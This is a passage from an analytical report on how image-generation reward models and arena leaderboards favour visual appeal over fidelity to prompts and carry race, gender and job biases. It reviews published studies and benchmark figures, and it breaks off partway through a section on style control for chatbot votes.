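Attractiveness mostly causes problems by making appeal outweigh other qualities, but optimising these scores can also make images less safe. In the PickScore experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues, sexual images increased more for women than for men, and the share of the visible body that was bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women. The classifier might judge women's clothing more strictly, which could explain the first result but not the second, because the bare-skin measure doesn't depend on that judgment.

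They ran a second test on prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as one for a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for starting noise that produced, say, a Black female doctor, then optimised the image for a reward model. These are the shares of non-White subjects whom a classifier labelled as White afterwards:

| Reward model | Non-White subjects relabelled as White |
|---|---|
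| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White subjects nearly always stayed White. ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness but did badly here, so a model that is less biased in one way isn't necessarily less biased in others.

The shift toward White subjects seems to depend on whether the noise is adjusted to raise or lower the score. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted it to lower the score, non-White subjects were more likely to keep their race. That would be unexpected if these generators drew White people by default and any disturbance to the carefully chosen noise returned them to that default. The classifier is a further concern because it relies on CLIP, and HPS is also built on CLIP. But ImageReward isn't, and it produced nearly as large a shift.

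The scores also reflected job stereotypes. When images differed mainly in a person's race or gender, reward models tended to score images of men higher for jobs mostly held by men, and images of women higher for jobs mostly held by women. Men also scored higher for some jobs mostly held by women, but women didn't score higher for any jobs mostly held by men. Some of the images also differed in details such as earrings or background. Xu's results are a reason for caution about such comparisons, but they concern only skin lightness, so they don't contradict findings about race, which also involve facial features and hair.

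These patterns also have sources other than reward models. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, report that Stable Diffusion itself associates attractive faces with positive traits. Aesthetic scores can also affect which images a generator is trained on. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), filtering a large dataset by LAION-Aesthetics scores tends to keep images whose captions mention women and remove those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

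In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced such biases from people's choices to generated videos. In HPD v2, raters tended to prefer images of men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they tended to prefer images of women for 11 of 18, which could easily be chance. Cai and colleagues then trained copies of one video generator on different reward models, gave them prompts that didn't specify gender, and had AI models identify the people shown.

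| Reward model used in training | Videos showing men | Chance that two videos show different ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 14% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% | 13% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% | 10% |
| PickScore | 69% | 15% |

HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 are versions of the same reward model, but training with them moved the generator in opposite directions. HPSv2.1 made the videos more balanced by gender but less diverse by ethnicity. The gender balance improved because HPSv2.1 scores women slightly higher and the original generator showed mostly men. If the generator had already shown mostly women, the same training would probably have made the imbalance worse, even as the reward score went up.

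## Prompts that ask for unattractive images

The request for an unattractive face is a small example of a conflict test, in which the picture that best follows the instruction is not the most appealing one. Ordinary prompts rarely separate the two qualities. If someone asks for a dog in a park, the best-looking picture is usually as faithful as any other, so a reward model that chooses it could be responding to either fidelity or appeal. But if someone asks for a dark, badly blurred photograph of the dog, a judge should choose the blurred picture if they care about the request and a sharp, sunny one if they care about looks.

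Suppose that a reward model's score is $w_a a + w_f f$, where $a$ is appeal and $f$ is fidelity. Compared with the sunny picture, the blurred one gains $F$ in fidelity and loses $A$ in appeal. The reward model chooses the blurred picture only if

$$w_f F > w_a A$$

With weights of 0.7 for appeal and 0.3 for fidelity, as in the invented leaderboard example, the gain in fidelity would have to be more than 2.3 times the loss of appeal for the faithful image to score higher. A conflict test therefore gives information about the weights that ordinary prompts don't. The result also depends on how severe the requested flaws are, since slight grain reduces appeal less than melted shapes do.

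### 300 captions in two versions

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, published at ICML 2026 as *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and chose two to four visual qualities for each, such as clarity, brightness or emotion. The rater instructions for VisionReward, a dataset of detailed image ratings, describe what a poor rating on each quality looks like. The researchers used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to add these descriptions to the captions, so a plain request for a cat might become a request for a blurry cat with noise and distortion.

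Generators then made one image from each version of the prompt. This report calls these the ordinary image and the unattractive image, although the second sometimes came out pretty. Reward models scored both against the unattractive prompt, and Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to judge which image matched that prompt better. They dropped ties and counted how often each reward model agreed with Qwen3-VL.

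| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPS (first version) | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| CLIP | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| BLIP | 0.965 | 0.888 |

CLIP and BLIP, which learned to match images with text and had no training on preferences, did best, so the prompts weren't too complicated for small models. ImageReward, PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 are built on models of these two types, so preference training is the most likely cause of their lower results. The comparison is less informative for HPSv3, which has a different base. However, its developers kept only pairs on which raters clearly agreed, which may have left it few conflicts to learn from.

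Accuracy flatters most of these models. The unattractive image was usually the right answer, because the generator had made it from the very prompt in question. The published figures show how lopsided the test was. Guo and colleagues also report F1, a score that gives no credit for correctly choosing the ordinary image. If $h$ is the share of pairs in which a model correctly chose the unattractive image, then

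$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + 1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

CLIP's F1 of 0.954 gives an $h$ of about 0.90, or at least 0.88 after allowing for rounding. A program that chose the unattractive image every time, without looking at either, would therefore have scored about 0.90 and beaten every preference-trained model in the table. (BLIP's F1 of 0.972 implies a much smaller share, which is impossible for the same pairs, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.)

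AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this advantage. It is the chance that a model favours the unattractive image more strongly in a pair where that image is right than in a pair where the ordinary image is right. The program that never looks scores 0.5. By this measure, PickScore distinguishes the two kinds of pair to some extent, but HPSv2.1 barely does. The AUROC figures are less precise than the accuracies because the ordinary image was right in only about a tenth of the pairs.

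HPSv3's 0.385 is worse than chance, which is what a score that mostly followed appeal would produce. The ordinary image mostly wins when the generator has failed to make the other one unattractive. Both images then look polished, so there is little basis for HPSv3 to score the one meant to be unattractive lower. When the generator succeeds, that image is ugly and HPSv3 penalises it.

A low result could still mean either of two things. The reward model may ignore the words asking for blur, or it may respond to them but give looks more weight. Guo and colleagues scored both images against both prompts, which makes it possible to find out. Write $O$ and $U$ for the ordinary and unattractive images, $p_O$ and $p_U$ for their prompts, and $r$ for the score. Then calculate

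$$[r(U,p_U) - r(O,p_U)] - [r(U,p_O) - r(O,p_O)]$$

An image's appeal does not depend on the prompt it is scored against, so under the simple weighted model appeal cancels and only the response to the prompt remains. A result near zero would mean that the prompt has almost no effect on the reward model's scores. If the result were clearly positive but the model still scored the wrong image higher, that would mean appeal outweighs the prompt's effect.

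### Checking the answer key

The whole table depends on Qwen3-VL's judgments. To check them, Guo and colleagues had 18 people each label ten examples from a set of 40. Agreement between Qwen3-VL and the average human answer was 0.80 by weighted kappa, which penalizes choosing opposite images more than one side calling a tie. With ties removed, Qwen3-VL agreed with people 92.3% of the time.

The kappa is good evidence, but the 92.3% adds little. If the 40 examples resembled the rest, always choosing the unattractive image would have scored nearly as high. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97% even if only one of the 40 was a tie.

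Qwen3-VL also wrote the unattractive prompts, so it may have easily detected "muddy colour" as it uses the term. The human check has limited coverage of emotion because Guo and colleagues removed images that might upset the raters. Forty examples are also too few to show whether Qwen3-VL is reliable on lighting but poor on composition.

These problems don't seem large enough to explain HPSv3's poor result. For its choices to be correct, Qwen3-VL would have to be wrong in about 62% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the human check. A second judge, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with Qwen3-VL in 85.3% of cases, and that figure is probably too low because Guo and colleagues counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the ordinary image. CLIP and BLIP, which are very different kinds of model from Qwen3-VL, also agreed with it. The answer key is less reliable for small differences, such as the one between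 PickScore and the first version of HPS.

### Angry faces and deliberate blur

Two further tests don't rely on Qwen3-VL for the right answer. In one, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and had an image editor change the expression to anger, fear or sadness while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Each model then had to pick the face that matched a prompt naming the negative emotion. Random guessing would be right half the time.

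| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher than the angry one 81% of the time. In an example on the conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), the happy face scored 14.6 and the angry one 11.4.

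However, the happy face was always the original image, and the negative one was always an edited copy. Editing can leave small flaws, which could lead a reward model to score the original higher for reasons unrelated to emotion. Editing angry faces into happy ones would show how much these flaws affect the scores. They probably don't explain the whole result, because HPSv3 did much worse on anger than on sadness, even though the same editor produced both images.

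The other test used real photographs. An AI agent searched AVA, a collection from photography websites, for pictures with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects, and 2,928 remained after filtering. A language model wrote two captions for each, one describing its content and style and the other only its content. An image generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against the full caption, which described a style that only the photograph had.

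On average, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for the look of degraded film. If HPSv3 simply scored generated images higher than photographs, the gap should be similar for every style. The result is good evidence that HPSv3 penalises these styles even when the prompt asks for them, although some of the photographers may have blurred their pictures by accident.

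Paintings also score badly. About 10,000 of them averaged 5.86 on HPSv3 when scored against captions written by a language model, which would rank tenth of 12 on the HPSv3 leaderboard of August 2025. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so poor captions don't explain the low scores. But the leaderboard's generators worked from different prompts, so this ranking is only illustrative.

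### What happened to the generators

A reward model that dislikes ugliness can serve as a detector of it. Guo and colleagues scored each generator's images with HPSv3 against the ordinary prompt, to measure how much conventional polish the generator gave up when asked. These are the averages (the ordinary scores follow from the published differences):

| Generator | Further tuned for | Ordinary image | Unattractive image | Fall |
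|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | — | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| SDXL | — | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | Appeal | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | — | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, with PickScore | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
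| The same, with GenEval | Objects, counts and colours | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux is the clearest failure. Its images hardly changed when the prompt was for something unattractive, and in about 64% of cases Qwen3-VL rated the image meant to be unattractive as matching its prompt no better than the ordinary image did. DanceFlux also followed prompts for happiness better than prompts for anger. BLIP scored its faces 0.61 for happiness when the prompt was for happiness, but only 0.27 for anger when the prompt was for anger. The base model, Flux Dev, scored 0.50 for happiness and 0.51 for anger.

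Playground's results are harder to interpret. Its images lost slightly more polish than SDXL's when the prompt called for unattractive ones, but they still looked better because Playground makes better-looking images in general. Guo and colleagues' tests of image scores compare the unattractive images directly, so they would count that general improvement against Playground. The success rate avoids this problem because it measures only how often a generator's unattractive image matched the unattractive prompt better than its own ordinary image did. Playground's success rate was also lower than SDXL's ($p < 10^{-5}$), so the case against it is fairly convincing.

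The exception is Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore. Guo and colleagues compared the prompts where only the tuned version succeeded with those where only the base version did, and found no sign that tuning had reduced success ($p = 0.57$). But the tuned version's unattractive images scored 10.7 for polish, up from 6.5 before tuning. Both results can hold because any improvement in the match, however slight, counts as a success. The tuned generator seems to have responded to the request about as often, but less strongly.

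PickScore was also far better than HPSv2.1 at recognising the requested image, and the generator tuned on it held up better than DanceFlux. A reward model's faults may pass to the generators trained on it, but two cases are too few to establish this, especially since the generators and training methods differed.

Tuning for fidelity on GenEval, which checks details such as the number and colour of objects, also left the response to prompts for unattractive images almost unchanged. Getting those details right and producing a gloomy image on request appear to be partly separate skills, so a developer who reports progress on the first shouldn't assume progress on the second.

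Nano Banana, a closed model from Google, did well on both kinds of prompt. Its ordinary images were about as polished as those of Flux Dev, but when asked for unattractive images, it produced ones with almost none of that polish. Evidently, one generator can do both, though outsiders can't tell how Google achieved this. A leaderboard that scored only ordinary images with HPSv3 would rank DanceFlux above Nano Banana.

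### Average taste and the user's request

Most people who ask for a dog in a park want a nice picture. If developers make pleasing images the default, these users don't have to type "sharp, well lit, anatomically correct" every time. Blur and noise can also be seen as technical flaws, in which case a generator that usually avoids them is working properly.

Guo and colleagues reply that, of the qualities they tested, only clarity could count as technical. Brightness, realism and emotion are choices of style, and photographers also use blur on purpose. They also argue that people with unusual needs shouldn't lose control of the tool to please the majority. On their project page, they say that instruction fidelity should take priority over general taste.

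This seems right for explicit requests. The argument for a pleasing default applies when the prompt leaves the style open, and it gives no reason to override a prompt that specifies one. But someone who gives a vague prompt, such as "a sad day at the beach", may want grey skies and good composition, and average taste is a sensible guide to composition.

In fairness, the reward models do what their developers built them to do. HPD v2's instructions put appeal first, so HPSv2.1's poor result on conflict prompts is unsurprising. Guo and colleagues accept this and object to the goal itself. This defence works for the reward model, but not for a developer who cites its score as evidence that a generator follows prompts.

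Preference leaderboards give developers little reason to fix the problem. As with toxic prompts, requests for ugly pictures are so rare that a model could lose every one of those votes and its rating would barely drop.

Some of the wider claims are more speculative. Guo and colleagues worry that users will adapt their taste to what generators give them, and that developers will then train the next models on those users' votes. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have marked down Manet's *Olympia*. It may well have, but *Olympia* is a selected example of a painting that critics hated and museums later valued. Most pictures that people dislike don't start an art movement. The case for following the prompt doesn't depend on whether people will later admire the result.

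Guo and colleagues suggest letting users set how strongly general taste affects their images. Another possible remedy is to require an image to pass a threshold for matching the prompt before its beauty counts, as *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* does. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the method multiplies the combined reward of each image that passes by a factor that grows with its aesthetic score. If the prompt asked for a blurred photograph, the reward would still favour the least blurred image that passed.

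### The opposite complaint

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, think that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP have the reverse fault. They argue that these models mark down rich, beautiful images because they contain more than the prompt mentions. Their explanation treats CLIP's score for an image $v$ and a text $t$ as roughly

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

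where $I(v;t)$ is the information that the image and the text share, and $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the total information in each. If a detailed background adds 20% to the information in the image but nothing to the shared part, the score falls by about 9%. CLIP doesn't actually calculate any of these quantities, so the formula is closer to an analogy than a derivation.

To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had language models expand 800 short prompts with suitable details and style, then generated images from both versions. These are the average scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo:

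| Score | Short prompt | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

All five scores that take the prompt into account fell, both here and for the five other generators. The drops in HPS v2 and PickScore were tiny here but larger for Stable Diffusion 1.5. That generator is old, and its images may not have kept to the original subject when the prompt was long, in which case they deserved lower scores.

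Ba and colleagues also found evidence to the contrary when they compared images from expanded prompts with images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred. PickScore scored the more elaborate image higher in 75.4% of comparisons, HPS v2 in 71.6%, and CLIP in 52.8%. The elaborate images came from a newer generator, which may explain much of this result. Still, preference training seems to have reduced the fault they describe.

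Ba and colleagues also assumed that the elaborate image was always better. Experts checked a sample to confirm that the prompts and images met the requirements, but the labels came from how the images were made, not from people choosing between them. The new scoring models they trained on these labels picked the elaborate image 100% of the time. The models may have learned to recognise the newer generator's images instead of what people like.

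The evidence from people is better. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, considering both how well the images expressed the prompt and how attractive they were. They preferred images from a generator tuned on HP, one of the new scores, to those from the untuned generator 70.9% of the time. HP is calculated from the image alone, without the prompt, so this result doesn't show whether the annotators were responding to the images' attractiveness or to how well they expressed the prompt.

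Both diagnoses can be right, even about the same reward model. Ba and colleagues studied prompts that left room for extra detail, while Guo and colleagues studied prompts that ruled out conventional beauty. Take a score with a weight of 0.7 on appeal and 0.3 on text matching, with invented changes in each:

| Choice | Change in appeal | Change in text match | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding unrequested detail | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
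| Adding requested blur | −2.0 | +3.0 | −0.50 |

This score slightly penalises the harmless detail and heavily penalises the requested blur. Changing the weights can't reliably fix both, because more weight on appeal would reduce the penalty for the detail but increase the penalty for the blur, and more weight on text matching would do the reverse. The text-match score penalises the detail because it wrongly treats anything the prompt doesn't mention as a failure of fidelity.

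A score that is good at choosing between two finished images can still be a bad target for training. CLIP does well on conflict prompts, but when Ba and colleagues trained a generator on it, training collapsed and the generator's GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Tuning on PickScore instead lowered the GenEval score to 0.66, mostly through errors in colour.

Ba and colleagues' solution multiplies HP by a score called ICT, which measures how much of the prompt an image contains and doesn't penalise additions. The generator tuned on the combined score kept its GenEval score, at 0.70. Conflict prompts would be a harder test. Suppose a prompt asks for a blurred photograph. A sharp picture with 80% of the requested content and an HP score of 0.78 would get a combined score of 0.62, higher than the 0.60 for a blurred picture with all of the requested content and an HP score of 0.60.

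## A public image leaderboard compared with checklists of prompt requirements

Requests for blurred photographs and angry faces are rare, so conflict prompts can't show how well a leaderboard tracks fidelity on the requests people usually make. A more direct check is to list every requirement in users' own prompts, count how many each generator meets, and compare that count with the generator's leaderboard rank.

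### What Arena's categories leave mixed

Arena's text-to-image leaderboard works like Chatbot Arena, but with images instead of text answers. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) describes it as comparing models' "ability to generate images that match text descriptions". That ability is instruction fidelity, but the votes record overall preference.

After analysing more than 4 million prompts, Arena made two changes. The first was to add a language-model filter that removes about 15% of prompts. Some of the removed prompts ask for a video or a written CV, and one reads only "Random sfw". With the filter on, strong models' ratings rose and weak models' ratings fell, as expected from removing random votes. For example, if a model wins 60% of meaningful comparisons but 15% of all votes are random, it wins $0.85 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.50 = 58.5\%$ overall, and its measured lead falls from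 70 Elo points to 60.

The second change was a set of seven overlapping categories, such as portraits, art, commercial design and text rendering. Each category leaderboard uses the same voting and rating method as the main one, but only for prompts of that type. The rankings are therefore split by type of request, but they still don't show why voters preferred an image. In the text rendering category, an attractive poster with a spelling mistake can still beat a plain one with correct spelling. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits, and attractive faces could explain that difference as easily as accurate ones.

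### Second place as a sign of progress

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (10 August 2026) reports that the company's new image generator scored 79 Elo points higher than MAI-Image-2.5 overall and 91 points higher in text rendering. The next section is headed "Another step up in quality". By the Elo formula, the new version should beat the old one about 61% of the time overall and about 63% of the time on prompts that ask for text.

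This is good evidence that voters prefer the new version, but weaker evidence for "stronger text rendering", which the announcement lists among the gains without any count of spelling errors. An earlier post, Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, went further and said such evaluations had demonstrated strengths including prompt adherence. A later post, Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6*, advertises the best "price-per-Elo", which treats votes as a measure of quality.

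According to Arena, developers can also test unreleased versions on the site under codenames. A company that tests several and releases the top scorer selects for whatever mix of qualities voters reward.

Rank is also a poor measure of progress because it depends on competitors. Arena (2026) listed 88 models in its Art category on 29 November. MAI-Image-2.6 was seventh with 1,333 points, and its successor, MAI-Image-2.7, was fourth with 1,376. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422, four points ahead of the runner-up, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of less than 51% between the two.

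### A checklist worked by hand

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, built a fidelity test from Arena's own logs. Several of them work for Arena, so they had no obvious reason to find fault with its leaderboard. They had Gemini 3 Pro turn each prompt into a list of yes/no questions, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer the questions by looking at the picture. (The Gecko study put similar questions to people.)

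Each question can depend on others, called its parents. If the answer to a parent is no, the checker doesn't ask the dependent question and scores it 0. Writing $v_q$ for the checker's answer to question $q$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $P(q)$ for its parents, the score $s$ over a list $Q$ is

$$y_q = v_q \prod_{r \in P(q)} y_r, \qquad s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} y_q$$

Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog asleep on a green sofa, next to a red lamp", and the generator draws a brown cat instead of the dog but gets everything else right. A lenient checker might still mark "the dog is brown" as correct because the cat is brown.

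| Question | Parents | Answered separately | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a dog? | — | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Is the dog brown? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Is the dog asleep? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Is there a sofa? | — | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is the sofa green? | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Is the dog on the sofa? | 1, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Is there a lamp? | — | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Is the lamp red? | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Is the lamp next to the sofa? | 4, 7 | 1 | 1 |
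| Score | | 8/9 = 0.89 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

A second picture has a sleeping dog on a sofa beside a lamp, but all three are the wrong colour. It scores 6/9, or 0.67, under both scoring methods. That is lower than the cat picture's score if the checker answers every question separately, but higher if dependencies count. The second result seems right for someone who asked for a dog.

The rule also gives requirements weights that nobody chose. An image loses four points for a missing dog and one for a lamp of the wrong colour, only because the prompt contains more details about the dog. Among the prompts that Ban and colleagues used to train generators, one question had 52 others depending directly on it.

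A mistake on a parent question spreads in the same way to the questions that depend on it. For one prompt, Gemini 3 Flash found a peepal tree in the picture when asked the questions one at a time, but not when asked them all together. Missing the tree cancelled three more questions about it.

### Eleven systems ranked twice

Ban and colleagues picked the benchmark's 310 prompts for being long and producing many questions. The prompts average about 2,500 characters, four times the average length in a random sample from the same logs, and have about 31 questions each.

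| System | Requirements met | Arena rating | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1244 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 1170 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 1242 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 1109 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 1132 | 21 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 1152 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 1115 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 1148 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 1130 | 22 |
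| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 1151 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 0.523 | 1049 | 42 |

The best system missed four or five requirements per prompt on average and scored 33 percentage points higher than the worst. The rank correlation between arena and checklist scores is about 0.64, and the system with the higher arena rating also met more requirements in 40 of the 55 possible pairs, with one tie. With 11 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from just above 0 to about 0.9. The abstract's claim that high arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness" is too strong for these results. The body of the paper is more careful and calls arena rank "a weak proxy".

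Most of the agreement comes from the top and bottom of the lists. The same three systems lead both lists, and Ideogram is last on both. The other seven have arena ratings within 43 points of one another, and the correlation among them is about −0.3. Someone choosing between HunyuanImage 3.0 and Recraft V4 by arena rank would pick the one that met 61% of requirements over the one that met 79%.

### Harder prompts, a narrow group or a faulty checker

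Ban and colleagues conclude that voters sometimes put looks ahead of details. Other factors could also weaken the correlation, and the paper's published figures are enough to test some of these factors.

One possible explanation is that voters mostly saw ordinary prompts, while the benchmark uses very long ones. But Ban and colleagues also scored the same 11 systems on DPG-Bench and DSG, two older checklist benchmarks with much shorter prompts. Those scores have rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.62 with the arena ratings, so shortening the prompts makes almost no difference to the correlation. The three checklist benchmarks correlate 0.77 to 0.92 with one another, as expected if they measure fidelity and the arena measures something partly different. Some of that agreement must come from using the same model to check all three, though.

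Prompt difficulty may matter more in image editing. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ranked editing models by having a vision-language model compare their outputs in pairs. Its rankings had a correlation with arena rank of 0.87 for basic edits and 0.80 for edits that needed reasoning, but 0.50 for edits that combined several source images, where only nine models could be compared.

A narrow group of systems lowers a correlation as well. Using ratings instead of ranks, the correlation in the table is $r = 0.69$. If the relationship were the same across a group whose ratings were $u$ times as spread out, the correlation would be

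$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

With $u = 1.5$, it rises to 0.82. This is a modest limitation, since the 11 systems already range from 3rd place to 42nd.

Errors by the checker are a less likely explanation. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 1,773 questions, though Ban and colleagues measured this on easier prompts and on images from one older generator. The two best checkers they tried passed too many requirements, rejecting only 81% to 85% of those that a picture had failed to meet. But if the error rates are the same for every system, they can't change the ranking. Suppose a checker passes 97% of the requirements a picture meets and 17% of those it doesn't. True scores of 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.81 and 0.65, so the gap shrinks but the order and the correlation stay the same.

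Only errors that differ between systems would matter. A checker that was lenient towards polished pictures would probably make the checklist agree more with the arena. The checklist could also favour Google's generators, since both the question writer and the checker are Gemini models and Gemini 3 Pro Image came first. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead, Grok Imagine edged ahead by 0.803 to 0.802. But no system moved more than one place, and the rank correlation with the arena was still about 0.65. Google's two Imagen models came eighth and ninth with both question writers.

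The difference in format is harder to dismiss, since some of the gap between the checklist and the arena could come from comparing scores with votes. On one set of editing prompts, Li and colleagues found a correlation with arena rank of 0.36 when a model had scored images one at a time and 0.86 when a model compared them in pairs. But the single-image scores came from several papers, which may have made them less consistent, and a 31-item checklist should be steadier than one overall grade.

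### Whether voters favoured appeal

The bigger problem with the conclusion about aesthetics is that Ban and colleagues never measured the appeal of the 11 systems' pictures. They do report what happened when they trained two open generators on different reward models. These are the shares of requirements met on the 310 hard prompts afterwards:

| Trained on | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
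|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Training on a preference score alone lowered fidelity in two cases and raised it in four, though one of those gains was almost zero. So preferences and fidelity don't always conflict, and in any case these reward models were trained on the choices of people other than Arena's voters.

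Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, provide the missing measurement for a different group of generators. They tested 18 systems, some of them variants of the same model, on 4,000 prompts in Chinese and English. One judge model graded alignment with the prompt from 1 to 10. Another graded aesthetics from 0 to 5 by comparing each picture with reference images of known quality. Separate software checked any lettering. The published averages give these rank correlations across the 18 systems:

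| | Alignment | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.71 | |
| Share of requested phrases spelled exactly right | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Character F1 (also penalises extra text) | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Liang and colleagues describe understanding a scene and rendering text as almost independent abilities. Based on the table, this independence seems to depend on how one measures text. Several of the strongest systems automatically expand the user's prompt and add unrequested words. Nano Banana 2 included 82% of the required characters, but only 43% of the characters it drew were correct. Whether the extra words are a failure of fidelity depends on the request, since they would ruin a logo but might not matter in a street scene.

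The 0.71 correlation also has weaknesses. Structural flaws such as deformed anatomy cap the aesthetics grade and also count against fidelity. Among the 15 open systems alone, the correlation is 0.50. But the grades rank generators much as people do. When people judged 2,000 pairs of images for each quality independently, the resulting model rankings correlated 0.91 with the alignment grades and 0.83 with the aesthetics grades.

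Individual models can still improve on one quality alone. Qwen-Image-2512 has a higher aesthetics grade than the earlier Qwen-Image, 2.70 compared with 2.56, which raised it from 14th to joint 5th. Its alignment score was almost unchanged, at 7.43 compared with 7.44, and it ranked 15th instead of 14th.

If appeal and fidelity correlate 0.71 across systems, even voters who cared only about looks would produce a leaderboard that partly tracked fidelity. Let voters give appeal a weight of $w$ and fidelity $1-w$, and suppose the two vary equally and have a correlation of $\phi$. The correlation between votes and fidelity is then

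$$r = \frac{w\phi + (1-w)}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2w(1-w)\phi}}$$

With $\phi = 0.71$, this gives 0.71 if voters care only about appeal, 0.85 if appeal has a weight of 0.7, and 0.92 if the weights are equal. The observed 0.64 is closest to 0.71, which somewhat supports Ban and colleagues' reading. But the two benchmarks tested different systems, measurement error would lower all three predictions, and the interval around 0.64 easily includes 0.85.

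There is also direct evidence that people reward fidelity to some extent. In a small study by Ban and colleagues, people chose pictures from the version of Stable Diffusion trained on both the checklist and PickScore over pictures from the version trained on PickScore alone in 56.2% of comparisons. With about 300 votes, the 95% interval is roughly 51% to 62%, so the preference is probably real but small. Better looks could explain some of it, since the study didn't control for appeal.

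Arena could answer the question much more directly with its own records, which contain the prompt, both pictures and the vote. Researchers could run the checklist on the pictures people compared, have separate raters score their appeal, and estimate how much differences in checklist score and in appeal each changed the chance of winning. This would avoid the mismatch in prompts and provide thousands of comparisons to analyze instead of 11 systems.

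## Style and substance in votes on chatbot answers

Arena's style control already adjusts chatbot ratings for some parts of appeal, which is possible because software can count the words, headings and bullet points in an answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

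### A Bradley–Terry model with style added

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each feature of style. With one feature, the logarithm of the odds that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = (\beta_i-\beta_j) + \gamma z_{ij}$$

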